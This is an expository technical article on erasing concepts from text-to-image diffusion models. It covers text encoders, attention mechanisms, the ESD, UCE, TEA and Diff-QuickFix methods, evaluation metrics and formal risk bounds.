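# Large language-model text encoders and concept erasure in image generators

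## How a prompt reaches the image, and what erasing a concept means

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. Nearly all current systems pair two networks. The text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, together called the conditioning, and the image backbone (a U-Net or a transformer) uses them to turn random noise into the picture. Developers train the backbone on very large collections of captioned images, so it can usually draw things that somebody later wants removed, such as living painters' styles, cartoon characters, real people and unsafe scenes.

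Concept erasure changes a trained generator so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept. An alternative is to filter the training data and retrain from scratch, but this takes a lot of computing and works only in part. Stable Diffusion is a family of open generators that Stability AI first released in 2022. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training version 2.0 on filtered images took 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 test prompts, that model still produced 417 images in which a detector found exposed body parts, compared with 796 for the unfiltered version 1.4.

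Researchers built the first erasure methods in 2023 for Stable Diffusion models with a CLIP encoder. Newer generators supplement or replace CLIP with the text-only language model T5 or a chat-style model such as Qwen. When an erased concept comes back in one of these systems, the encoder may still represent it or the backbone may still be able to draw it, and where to erase depends on the cause.

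### From words to conditioning

A tokenizer first cuts a prompt such as "a musician in front of the Eiffel Tower" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* that T5's tokenizer splits about 32% of the words in the captions of MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. The encoder looks up a starting vector for each token and passes the vectors through its layers. In each layer, attention updates each token's vector with a weighted mixture of the others, so by the last layer the vector for "Tower" also reflects "Eiffel".

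The encoder outputs a sequence with one vector per token. Some encoders also output a single pooled vector for the whole prompt. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, points out that the pooled vector keeps only coarse information, so the backbone needs the sequence as well. A generator with several encoders joins their sequences end to end. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, according to *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026), reads 77 positions from one CLIP model, 77 from another and 256 from T5, or 410 in all.

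The encoder normally stays frozen while the backbone trains. Esser and colleagues computed the text vectors once for their entire dataset and stored them. The backbone therefore learns to generate images from one fixed set of vectors, and any later change to the encoder gives it inputs that differ from those it trained on.

Some systems add a step before encoding. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate language model that expands a short request into a detailed prompt, so the encoder may receive words the user never typed.

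### CLIP, T5 and decoder language models

OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million pairs of images and captions, so that a caption's vector lies close to that of its own image and far from those of other images. A generator uses only CLIP's text encoder, which is small, with about 124 million parameters according to Spingarn and colleagues. The encoder is causal, so the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. The vector at the closing marker therefore depends on the whole prompt and serves as the pooled summary. CLIP's training teaches it to link words to appearances but teaches it little about grammar. Earlier studies reviewed by Spingarn and colleagues found it largely insensitive to word order and weak on relations between objects.

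Google trained T5 only on text, to convert one piece of text into another. Image generators use only its encoder, which processes text in both directions, so every vector can draw on the entire prompt. The encoder of T5-XXL, the size common in image generation, has about 5 billion parameters, according to *NanoFLUX* (2026). T5 supplies a sequence of vectors but no pooled vector. *oboro* (2025) describes CLIP as handling visual concepts and T5 as handling linguistic structure and spelling in models that use both encoders.

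A decoder-LLM encoder is a chat-style language model, such as Qwen, Gemma or Mistral, whose internal vectors (hidden states) condition the image generator. Its basic training task is to predict the next token, and it reads causally, from left to right. Qwen2.5-VL also accepts images, and its decoder attends to image and text in the same way (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives three reasons for choosing Qwen2.5-VL over a text-only model: its language and visual spaces are already aligned, it keeps strong language ability, and it can take an input picture for editing.

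Because a chat model takes input formatted as a conversation, Qwen-Image wraps the prompt in a chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking. It then reads the states of the model's last layer, discards those for the opening part of the template, and keeps those for the prompt and five template tokens that follow it (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*).

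CLIP and Qwen encode each token using only that token and the ones before it, while T5 uses the whole prompt. In the example prompt, "musician" comes before "Eiffel Tower", so its vector in CLIP and Qwen contains nothing about the tower. T5 can mix information about the tower into that vector, which complicates any edit aimed at the name's own tokens.

### Cross-attention and joint attention

Older generators bring the conditioning in through cross-attention. At every denoising step, and in each of several layers, the backbone computes a query vector for each position in the half-formed picture. From each text vector $c$ it computes a key $k = W_k c$ and a value $v = W_v c$, where $W_k$ and $W_v$ are matrices of learned weights. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, a survey of erasure methods, give the operation in its usual form:

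$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of a key vector. Image positions whose queries match the key for "Tower" receive mostly that token's value, which carries the landmark's appearance, while positions in the foreground receive mostly the musician's. The text vectors $c$ stay the same as the image forms, and each layer uses them through its own $W_k$ and $W_v$, so these matrices are a small, well-defined target for editing.

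Joint attention, which Esser and colleagues introduced with Stable Diffusion 3, puts text and image tokens into one sequence and lets them all attend to one another. It stacks the queries, keys and values from both sides, so $K = [K_{\text{text}}; K_{\text{image}}]$ and likewise for $Q$ and $V$. The text vectors therefore change from block to block in response to the image. Stable Diffusion 3 keeps separate weights for text and image, a design that clearly beat cross-attention when Esser and colleagues trained both on the same data. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) describes Z-Image, a 6-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Tongyi lab, as running both text and image through a single stream.

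How the text is fed in also affects how much a stronger encoder helps. *Mamoda2.5* (2026) reports four models trained from scratch under identical conditions, one for each combination of two encoders and two ways of feeding in the text. On GenEval, which tests whether images show the requested objects, colours and counts, the decoder model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 65.52 with cross-attention, below the 67.30 of umT5, a multilingual T5. When the text was placed in the same sequence as the image, Qwen3-VL scored 68.50 and umT5 67.93. The gaps are small and come from one developer's runs, but they suggest that encoder and backbone should be studied together.

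Li and colleagues (2026) traced how a prompt's meaning moves through the backbone of Qwen-Image. The image tokens absorb it from the prompt tokens in the first block. In the second block, five leftover template tokens pick up the object's identity from the image tokens, and in later blocks the image tokens attend far more to these template tokens than to the prompt. On GenEval's short prompts, 76% of the attention that image tokens paid to text went to the template tokens, though the share fell to about 29% on prompts averaging 82 tokens. The template tokens carry almost no information about the object when they enter the backbone, since replacing them with an average taken over 100 other prompts hardly changed the object in the picture. An edit that blocks the key for "Eiffel" in a late block may therefore miss the template tokens, which already carry the object's identity by then. This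 is an inference, because Li and colleagues did not test erasure.

Spingarn and colleagues replaced each word's vector with an average of that word's vectors across unrelated sentences, which kept only the word's identity and its position in the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein still produced images that a vision-language model judged about as good as before, even for prompts about counts and spatial relations. This suggests that the encoder supplies little more than an ordered list of words, and that the backbone works out how they relate. However, the test prompts mostly name the things they ask for. The experiment did not test the kind of context needed when a prompt asks for something, such as the Eiffel Tower, by a fact about it.

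### Which generators use which encoder

| Generator | Text encoder | How conditioning enters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2022) | CLIP | Cross-attention | Gandikota and colleagues; Xie and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 Medium (2024) | Two CLIP models and T5-XXL | Joint attention | Spingarn and colleagues; *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* |
| FLUX.1 (2024) | T5-XXL for the sequence, CLIP for the pooled vector | Joint attention | Spingarn and colleagues; *NanoFLUX* |
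| Lumina-Image 2.0 (2025) | Gemma-2-2B | Joint attention, one sequence | *oboro* |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Joint attention | *Qwen-Image Technical Report*; Li and colleagues |
| FLUX.2 (2025) | Mistral, about 24 billion parameters | Joint attention | Spingarn and colleagues |
| FLUX.2 Klein 4B | Qwen3-4B | Joint attention | *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* |
| Z-Image (2025) | Qwen3-4B | Joint attention, one sequence | *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* |
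| Qwen-Image-2.0 (2026) | Qwen3-VL | Joint attention | *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* |

DeepFloyd IF (2023) conditions a U-Net on T5-XXL alone, which makes it useful for separating the effect of T5 from that of CLIP. Sana combines a small Gemma 2 model with cross-attention. HiDream-I1 uses four encoders: two CLIP models, T5-XXL and Llama 3.1 8B.

The table shows that generators moved from CLIP to language models and from cross-attention to joint attention at nearly the same time, so a method that works on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but fails on Qwen-Image could be failing because of either change.

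### What counts as erasing

Xie and colleagues define a concept as any meaningful unit that a model can generate, from an object such as the Eiffel Tower to a painter's style or an abstract idea. The formal goal in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) is that, when a prompt includes the erased concept, the model's output must not belong to the set of images typical of that concept. After successful erasure of the Eiffel Tower, the example prompt should still produce a musician, but in front of something else, and a request for Big Ben should still produce Big Ben.

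How strict the definition is depends on which prompts "include" the concept. If only prompts containing the name count, a model can satisfy the definition and still draw the tower when a prompt describes it without naming it. Counting every prompt that would have produced the tower before the edit makes the requirement much stricter, but nobody can test all of those prompts.

### ESD: training the model to steer away

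Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, builds on the way diffusion models follow prompts. At each step the backbone predicts the noise $\epsilon$ in the current image $x_t$, once with the prompt $c$ and once without it. The sampler then pushes beyond the prompted prediction, an operation known as classifier-free guidance:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t,t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon(x_t,t)], \qquad \alpha > 1$$

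The bracket is the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture. ESD reverses it. Let $\epsilon^*$ stand for the predictions of the frozen original model. When the prompt is the concept to erase, $c$, the model in training learns to predict

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = (1+\eta)\,\epsilon^*(x_t,t) - \eta\,\epsilon^*(x_t,c,t)$$

which is the unprompted prediction minus $\eta$ times the bracket, so $\eta$ sets the strength. The formula follows from asking for a model that makes an image less probable the more strongly the original model associates it with $c$. Training needs only the concept's name. The model under training produces a partly denoised image for that name, the frozen copy makes its two predictions, and an update moves the trained model towards their reversed combination. The researchers repeat this 1,000 times.

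The effect of erasure also varies with which weights are trained. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, so the erasure depends on the prompt's wording. The researchers recommend it for named painters. Erasing "Van Gogh" with ESD-x left other painters' styles nearly intact. ESD-u changes the remaining weights and weakens the concept whether or not the prompt names it, but it does more damage to related concepts. In a test on ten object classes, ESD-u reduced a classifier's recognition rate from 78.2% to 12.6% for the erased class and to 63.2% for the other nine.

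### UCE: solving for new weights

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) does no training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, treat each $W_k$ and $W_v$ as a lookup table from text vectors to keys and values, and rewrite selected entries. For every concept $c_i$ in an edit set $E$ they choose a target output $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}}c_*$, where $c_*$ comes from an anchor prompt that lacks the concept. An artist's name, for example, can map to "art". A second set $P$ lists concepts to preserve. The new matrix minimises

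$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\lVert Wc_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\lVert Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum sends erased concepts to their anchors, and the second holds preserved ones where they were. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}}c_j c_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

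An earlier method, TIME, used a penalty $\lambda\lVert W - W^{\text{old}}\rVert^2$ instead of a preserved set. This is less selective because it keeps the whole matrix near its old values. UCE reduces to TIME when the preserved vectors are the coordinate axes. The edit takes under a minute.

Writing $M$ for the matrix that the solution inverts, a little algebra gives the change in weights as

$$W - W^{\text{old}} = \sum_E (v_i^* - W^{\text{old}}c_i)\,c_i^T M^{-1}$$

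The edit therefore moves another text vector $x$ in proportion to $c_i^T M^{-1}x$, which roughly measures how much $x$ resembles the erased vector after accounting for the preserved ones. If the encoder gives a description of the Eiffel Tower a vector unlike the one for its name, the edit leaves the description alone.

The method's main advantage is that it can erase many concepts, up to a limit. From a pool of 1,000 artists, it could erase 100 with little damage to ordinary images, but quality collapsed at 500.

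Both methods were designed for backbones that read CLIP vectors through cross-attention. UCE applies to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026). Joint attention also has text keys and values, but after the first block they no longer come from a fixed encoder output, so the lookup-table description fits less well. Researchers have therefore had to adapt both methods to models such as FLUX. The basic operations remain in use, and *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta et al., 2026) still describes erasure in diffusion models mainly as training against a safe teacher and remapping keys and values.

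In their original experiments, ESD and UCE leave the text encoder unchanged. Other methods edit it, which Kim and Qi note is attractive because an edited CLIP encoder can be used in any other generator that relies on CLIP.

### How researchers measure erasure

Attack success rate is the share of prompts meant to elicit the erased concept that produce images in which a detector finds it, so lower is better for the erasure method. Some papers report its complement, the erasure success rate. Both depend on the detector as much as on the model. In the ESD experiments on objects, the detector, a standard ResNet-50 image classifier, recognised a cassette player in only 15.6% of the unedited model's pictures. The fall to 0.6% after erasure therefore means much less than the fall for French horns, from 99.6% to 0.4%. With churches, ESD sometimes removed the crosses and left the building, and the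 classifier still detected a church in 54.2% of images. A detector that relied on crosses would have counted the same edit as a success.

Whether a style has been erased is harder still to judge, since no classifier can settle whether a picture looks like a given painter's work. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues asked 13 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture came from the same artist as five real works. Genuine works averaged only 3.85, so the raters were unsure even about those. The unedited model's imitations averaged 3.21, and images made after ESD-x erasure averaged 1.12.

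FID measures damage to image quality in general. It summarises two sets of images by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of their features in a vision network, and computes

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better. The score depends on the network that supplies the features. Esser and colleagues use CLIP features, so their values can't be compared with those in most erasure papers. Small differences mean little. One ESD-u model scored 13.68 against 14.50 for the original, which is not good evidence that erasure improves a generator.

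CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, using a CLIP model to compute the similarity between them. Higher is better. Scores are comparable only within a paper because scales differ: the ESD paper gives unedited Stable Diffusion 0.1592, while the UCE paper gives it 31.32. Researchers often use the score as a proxy for prompt fidelity, which is how completely an image shows what the prompt asked for apart from the erased concept. The score can fail to reflect over-erasure, the loss of concepts that were meant to stay. In the ESD paper's unsafe-content experiment, raising the strength $\eta$ from 1 to 3 doubled the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects, from 7% to 14%, while the CLIP score went from 0.1585 to 0.1586.

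## What can be proved about erasing in the text encoder

A text-to-image generator has the form $M(p) = G(\tau(p))$, where $p$ is the prompt, $\tau$ is the text encoder and $G$ is the image backbone, including the random noise it starts from. Joint attention fits this form too, because any processing of the text vectors after the encoder counts as part of $G$. If the encoder gives two prompts identical vectors, the backbone produces the same distribution of images for both. So if an edited encoder gives "a musician in front of the Eiffel Tower" exactly the vectors of "a musician in front of a bridge", the tower is erased for that prompt, even though the backbone could still draw it.

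Let $h(z)$ be the probability that the original backbone draws the concept from conditioning $z$. The concept's region is the set of $z$ for which $h$ is high. An encoder edit leaves this region in place, so it has to keep the vector for every wording outside it. A backbone edit has to lower the probability of drawing the concept throughout the part of the region that prompts can reach, so it can handle wordings that nobody anticipated if their vectors fall where the edit applies. An encoder edit handles a wording only if the changed weights happen to move its vector out of the region. Anyone who holds the model's weights can undo an encoder edit by loading the original encoder.

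### The concept risk bound

In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) use this decomposition to bound how often a model with an edited encoder still generates the concept. Their method, Text Encoder Alignment (TEA), retrains only the encoder. They define the concept risk $R_P$ as the probability that an image contains the concept when its prompt comes from a distribution $P$. Let $P_c$ be a distribution of prompts that produced the concept before the edit, and $P_{\neg c}$ a distribution of prompts that did not. The edited encoder maps these to distributions of conditioning, $D_c$ and $D_{\neg c}$. Since the backbone stays frozen, each risk is the average of $h(z)$ over the corresponding distribution.

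The bound depends on how easily a classifier can separate the two kinds of conditioning. Take a family $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers, each of which labels any $z$ as 1 or 0. For each classifier, compare how often it outputs 1 on concept prompts and on concept-free prompts. The H-divergence is twice the largest gap that any classifier in the family achieves:

$$d_{\mathcal H} = 2\sup_{\eta\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_{z\sim D_c}[\eta(z)=1]-\Pr_{z\sim D_{\neg c}}[\eta(z)=1]\Big|$$

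It ranges from 0, when no classifier beats guessing, to 2, when one separates the sets perfectly. The bound is then

$$R_{P_c} \le R_{P_{\neg c}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal H}$$

The proof uses the fact that the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 equals the integral, over all thresholds $t$ from 0 to 1, of the probability that the quantity exceeds $t$. Hence

$$R_{P_c}-R_{P_{\neg c}}=\int_0^1\Big(\Pr_{D_c}[h(z)>t]-\Pr_{D_{\neg c}}[h(z)>t]\Big)dt$$

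The test "$h(z)>t$" is a classifier. If $\mathcal H$ contains this test for every $t$, the difference inside the integral is at most $\frac12 d_{\mathcal H}$, and so is the integral. Informally, if the backbone drew the tower much more often for one set of prompts than for the other, we could use its output to tell the two sets apart.

Suppose concept-free prompts produce the concept 1% of the time, and the best classifier has 55% accuracy at telling the two kinds of prompt apart when given equal numbers of each. The gap in the definition is twice the accuracy minus one, here 0.10. The divergence is 0.2, and the concept risk is at most 1% + 10% = 11%. With 75% accuracy, the limit rises to 51%. The bound guarantees a risk of at most 2% only if the best classifier's accuracy is no higher than 50.5%, so it is useful only when the edited encoder makes the two kinds of prompt almost indistinguishable.

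A large divergence doesn't imply a high risk. Even after a perfect erasure, a classifier may separate prompts about Paris from prompts about tennis because their subjects differ. When Farashah and colleagues compared concept prompts with ordinary MS-COCO captions, their divergence estimate stayed close to 2 after the edit, so the bound exceeded 100%. The concept-free prompts therefore have to match the concept prompts in everything except the concept. Farashah and colleagues use a language model to write these matched anchor prompts.

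Alignment alone isn't enough either, because an encoder could make the two sets indistinguishable by moving harmless prompts into the concept's region, which would raise the risk on both. TEA therefore also penalises the encoder when the vectors of anchor prompts drift from their original values.

### Requests outside the measured distribution

The bound applies to whatever distribution $P_c$ a researcher chooses. If a fraction $w$ of real requests falls outside it, the overall risk is

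$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{covered}} + w\,R_{\text{uncovered}}$$

Suppose 10% of requests for the Eiffel Tower are indirect, the edit doesn't affect them, and 60% of them succeed. Then 6% of all requests still produce the tower, even if the edit blocks every request that names it. If the covered requests instead succeed at the 11% limit from the example above, the total is 15.9%.

A success rate of 60% is realistic for some concepts. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, measured an average of 58.7% on unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts that described the typical surroundings of five objects without naming them. The share $w$ is harder to estimate because it depends on the user. Someone who wants the concept will keep trying until a wording works and then reuse it, so for that person $w$ is close to 1.

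Mathematically, $P_c$ can include descriptions, paraphrases and prompts in other languages, but someone has to collect those prompts before anyone can train on them or measure the divergence. Coverage still depends on the choice of $P_c$, so the bound doesn't solve that problem.

### Measuring the divergence and driving it to zero

The proof requires an upper limit on the divergence, but the experiments give something closer to a lower limit. For each layer of the Stable Diffusion 1.4 encoder, Farashah and colleagues averaged the token vectors of each prompt and trained a linear classifier to separate concept prompts from anchors. They converted its test error $e$ into an estimate of the divergence, $2(1-2e)$, and averaged this over ten random splits of the data. A different classifier might separate the prompts better, which would mean the true divergence is higher than the estimate.

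Averaging the token vectors can hide information that the backbone uses. If an edited encoder leaves a trace of the tower as a shift of +1 in one token's vector and −1 in another's, the two cancel in the average, so the linear classifier does no better than chance and the estimate is zero. The backbone receives each token's vector separately and could still recover the tower. The backbone is also highly nonlinear, so a linear family may not contain the tests "$h(z)>t$" that the proof requires. A low estimate is therefore evidence that the edit worked, but it doesn't establish the guarantee.

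Farashah and colleagues also prove that their training has an equilibrium at which the divergence is exactly zero. Training is a game in which a discriminator tries to tell concept prompts from anchors by their vectors, while the encoder changes the vectors to defeat it. Let $q_c(z)$ and $q_a(z)$ be the probabilities of conditioning $z$ under concept prompts and anchor prompts. The discriminator's best strategy is to output $q_c/(q_c+q_a)$. Against that strategy, the quantity that the encoder minimises becomes

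$$-\log 2+\mathrm{KL}\!\left(q_c\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{q_c+q_a}{2}\right)$$

The KL term measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal, so the minimum occurs at $q_c=q_a$. At that point, no classifier can separate the prompts, and the concept risk cannot exceed the concept-free risk.

The theorem requires that the discriminator can represent any function and that at least one of the encoders that preserve utility makes the two distributions equal. The second condition assumes an answer to the hardest question in concept erasure, which is whether a concept can be removed without damaging anything else. The theorem also defines utility narrowly. An encoder preserves utility if it keeps the vectors of *anchor prompts* close to their original values on average, so it could still ruin images of Big Ben if no anchor prompt mentions Big Ben.

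The theorem shows that an equilibrium exists but does not show that a short training run reaches it. The trained system also differs from the theoretical one because its discriminator takes one token's vector at a time, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 has a separate discriminator for each of its three encoders. The backbone processes all these vectors together, so each encoder's output could look like that of some anchor prompt while the combination matches no anchor prompt.

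### Guarantees from other formal work

*Semantic Surgery* leaves all weights alone and edits each prompt's vectors before generation. It estimates how strongly the concept is present and subtracts that amount of the concept's direction, $\Delta e$. For the edited vectors $e'$, *Semantic Surgery* (2025) gives a limit on the concept's presence $g_c$:

$$g_c(e')\le\lambda_c\big(\xi+\delta_{\text{err}}\lVert\Delta e\rVert\big)$$

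Here $\lambda_c$ limits how quickly the concept's presence can change as the vectors move, $\xi$ is the error that remains when the method subtracts the right amount, and $\delta_{\text{err}}$ is the error in the estimated presence. An indirect prompt could break the last assumption. If a description of the Eiffel Tower leads the backbone to draw the tower but the estimator does not detect it, the method subtracts nothing and the guarantee no longer holds.

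*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes SCORE, a method that minimises the mutual information between the concept and the generated image, meaning how much the image reveals about whether the concept was requested. In the decomposition above, the image depends on the prompt only through the conditioning, so it can't reveal more about the concept than the conditioning does. Perfect alignment in the encoder would therefore be enough to reach SCORE's goal, but it isn't necessary, because a backbone can also discard the information it receives. Mutual information still depends on a distribution of prompts, so the coverage problem remains.

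Another approach is to test a finished model and attach a confidence level to the result. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) argue in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that attack success rates can't provide one, because they rise with the effort put into searching for prompts. On one model edited with UCE, the rate went from 0% after 100 queries to 65% after 10,000 and was still rising.

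Their certificate starts from the vectors of prompts about the concept and moves them by bounded amounts along a direction associated with it. Classifiers then check whether the moved vectors still encode the concept and whether the resulting images show it. Adding the classifiers' error rates and the sampling margins gives an upper limit that holds with 99% confidence. This addresses coverage for the backbone, because it samples a neighbourhood of conditioning vectors instead of relying on a list of wordings. It wouldn't suit an edit made only in the encoder, because feeding the original encoder's vectors to the unchanged backbone would give the same score as if nothing had been erased.

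The limit can be very loose. For violent content on the unedited SDXL-Turbo model, it was 73.7%, but only 15.8 points came from images in which the classifier found the concept. Another 26.8 points came from moved vectors that no longer seemed to encode the concept, which Mansi and colleagues count as failures as a precaution. Classifier error added 27.1 points and sampling margins added 4.0. Mansi and colleagues treat a gap between the certificate and measured attacks as a sign of hidden leakage, but part of any such gap may come from how cautiously the limit is calculated.

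The certified limit can also be too low. In 4 of 36 combinations of model, erasure method and type of concept, an automated search succeeded more often than the limit allowed. Mansi and colleagues found that the successful prompts were barely coherent and suggest that the direction they chose did not cover these prompts. The guarantee covers only the sampled neighbourhood, and a description of the Eiffel Tower may lie well outside it.

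Wang and colleagues prove a limit that applies wherever the edit is made. They require that *no* prompt produces the concept with probability above $\varepsilon$, which is much stricter than a condition on the average prompt. They then show that the edit must disturb other concepts by at least

$$\gamma\ge\kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the average distance by which the edit moves the backbone's internal activations for other concepts, $\kappa$ is the share of the erased concept's activation region that other concepts also occupy, and $L$ limits how quickly the probability of drawing a concept can change as activations move. To bring the erased concept's probability down to $\varepsilon$, an edit has to move that concept's activations by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$, which also moves any activations it shares with other concepts. If $\kappa>0$, no edit can both erase the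 concept perfectly and preserve the others perfectly.

The argument holds only if the edit moves every prompt whose activations fall in the erased concept's region, including prompts for other concepts. An encoder edit acts on the wording before these activations form, so in principle it might redirect "horse" and leave "donkey" alone. The theorem also measures movement in the activations, not damage to the image, so a donkey's activations could shift while the picture remains a good donkey.

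The evidence for real damage therefore comes from the experiments. Averaged over five objects, none of 13 erasure methods both blocked more than 90% of requests that named the object and kept more than 80% of its neighbours. AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder, blocked 98.5% and kept 71.5%. For castles, which had the lowest overlap, it blocked all the named requests and kept 83.1% of the neighbours. These results are consistent with the theorem, but they cover only five objects. Wang and colleagues also couldn't measure $\kappa$ in FLUX, because its joint attention lacks the layer they probe.

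### What a richer encoder changes

A better encoder can enlarge the set of wordings that reach the concept's region. CLIP gives heavy weight to the names of things. *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that in tests on the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the concept's own words dominated the prompt's vector, while an added instruction not to draw the concept had almost no effect. An encoder that also understands "the iron tower built for the 1889 exhibition in Paris" gives users more ways to request the Eiffel Tower. If it raised the success rate of indirect prompts from 20% to 60%, and these made up 10% of requests, leakage from them would rise from 2% to 6% of all requests, even if the edit handled the name as well as before.

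Other evidence suggests that a richer encoder might keep concepts further apart, which would make a name easier to remove without harming its neighbours. Wang and colleagues applied their overlap measure to text vectors. In SDXL's CLIP encoders, nine of ten concepts overlapped completely with their neighbours, whereas five concepts in FLUX's T5 encoder showed no overlap at any of four layers. They don't treat this as a controlled comparison because the models come from different families. The prompts also differed only in the concept's name, so the result doesn't show where T5 places a description of the concept.

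That location matters because a backbone edit aimed at a concept's name, such as UCE, affects a description of the concept only if the encoder maps the name and the description to similar vectors. An encoder edit could also affect both if it acts after their representations have converged.

Alternatively, the vectors for the name and the description may stay different, and the backbone may combine the meanings of the description's words. The experiments by Spingarn and colleagues suggest that backbones do much of this combining for ordinary prompts. In that case, an encoder edit aimed at the name would not block the description. To block it, the edit would have to alter the vectors for "iron", "tower", "1889" and "Paris", at least when they occur together, and many unrelated prompts use those words.

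## Where a concept sits inside CLIP, T5 and decoder language models

An encoder edit changes weights in specific layers, so it works only if those weights carry the concept. Researchers look for such weights by altering an encoder's internal vectors and checking how the picture changes. The search has gone well for CLIP and less well for T5, and it has barely begun for the decoder language models in newer generators.

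### Causal tracing in CLIP

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, studied Stable Diffusion with causal tracing, a method that others had used to find facts in language models. Its CLIP encoder has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network (an MLP). For a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", they ran the model in three ways:

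1. In the clean run, they generated the image normally and recorded the activations inside the model.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the starting vectors of "Van Gogh", and the picture lost the style.
3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but copied one activation from the clean run back into its place.

An activation is a causal state if copying it alone brings the style back. Basu, Zhao and colleagues repeated the third run across layers and, in the encoder, also across token positions. They judged each restored image by its CLIP score against the original caption, using a cut-off they set from human ratings of ten prompts for each attribute (objects, styles, colours and actions). The style prompts combined 80 everyday objects with seven artists or movements.

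The encoder had the same single causal state for all four attributes, the output of the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token, which is "Gogh" in this prompt. In the U-Net, many layers could each restore the image, and they differed between attributes. The U-Net's first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions.

In CLIP's text encoder, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of a name is the first that can combine information from the whole name. This happens in the first self-attention layer.

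The result could mean that this layer stores what a Van Gogh looks like, or that it only joins the two words into a name that later layers and the backbone interpret. Restoring the name there would repair the picture in either case, because everything after that point then runs nearly as normal. Restoring a later layer probably fails because each layer adds its output to a running total, which by then contains more of the corrupted signal.

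### Diff-QuickFix

A single causal site allows a very small edit. Diff-QuickFix, the method that Basu, Zhao and colleagues built on their finding, changes one matrix, the output projection $W$ of the first self-attention layer. It pairs each caption containing the concept with a replacement caption and solves

$$\min_{W}\sum_i\lVert Wk_i-v_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W^{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

Here $k_i$ is the vector that attention has gathered at the subject's last token, just before the projection. The target $v_i$ is the original matrix's output for the replacement caption. The second term is the penalty used in TIME, and the problem has an exact solution, as UCE's does.

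The edit takes less than a second, about 1,000 times faster than the methods that train the U-Net. Afterward, images matched the removed styles and objects about as weakly as they did after ESD. The same edit in any of the other 11 self-attention layers had no useful effect. These results support the traced location more strongly than the tracing does, because they show that changing the weights there changes the images. Basu, Zhao and colleagues also removed ten concepts at once and, in a separate test, 50 artists' styles.

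They also used the method to update facts. The unedited model drew Donald Trump for "the President of the United States", and the edit redirected the phrase to Joe Biden, who held the office at the time. The CLIP score against a caption with the old answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score against the new answer rose from 0.22 to 0.29. An encoder edit can therefore change whom a description refers to, but the editor has to supply the description. Removing "Eiffel Tower" by name would probably miss a description of it, because at the first layer the description's words have been combined only once.

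### The failed edits on DeepFloyd IF

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on other generators. They again found a single site in the encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses one CLIP model. They found none in DeepFloyd IF, which uses T5, or in SDXL, which uses two CLIP models. They conclude that a single site appears only when a generator uses one CLIP encoder on its own. Since SDXL doesn't use T5, T5 can't be the only reason the site disappears. SDXL may lack a single site because restoring one encoder leaves the other corrupted.

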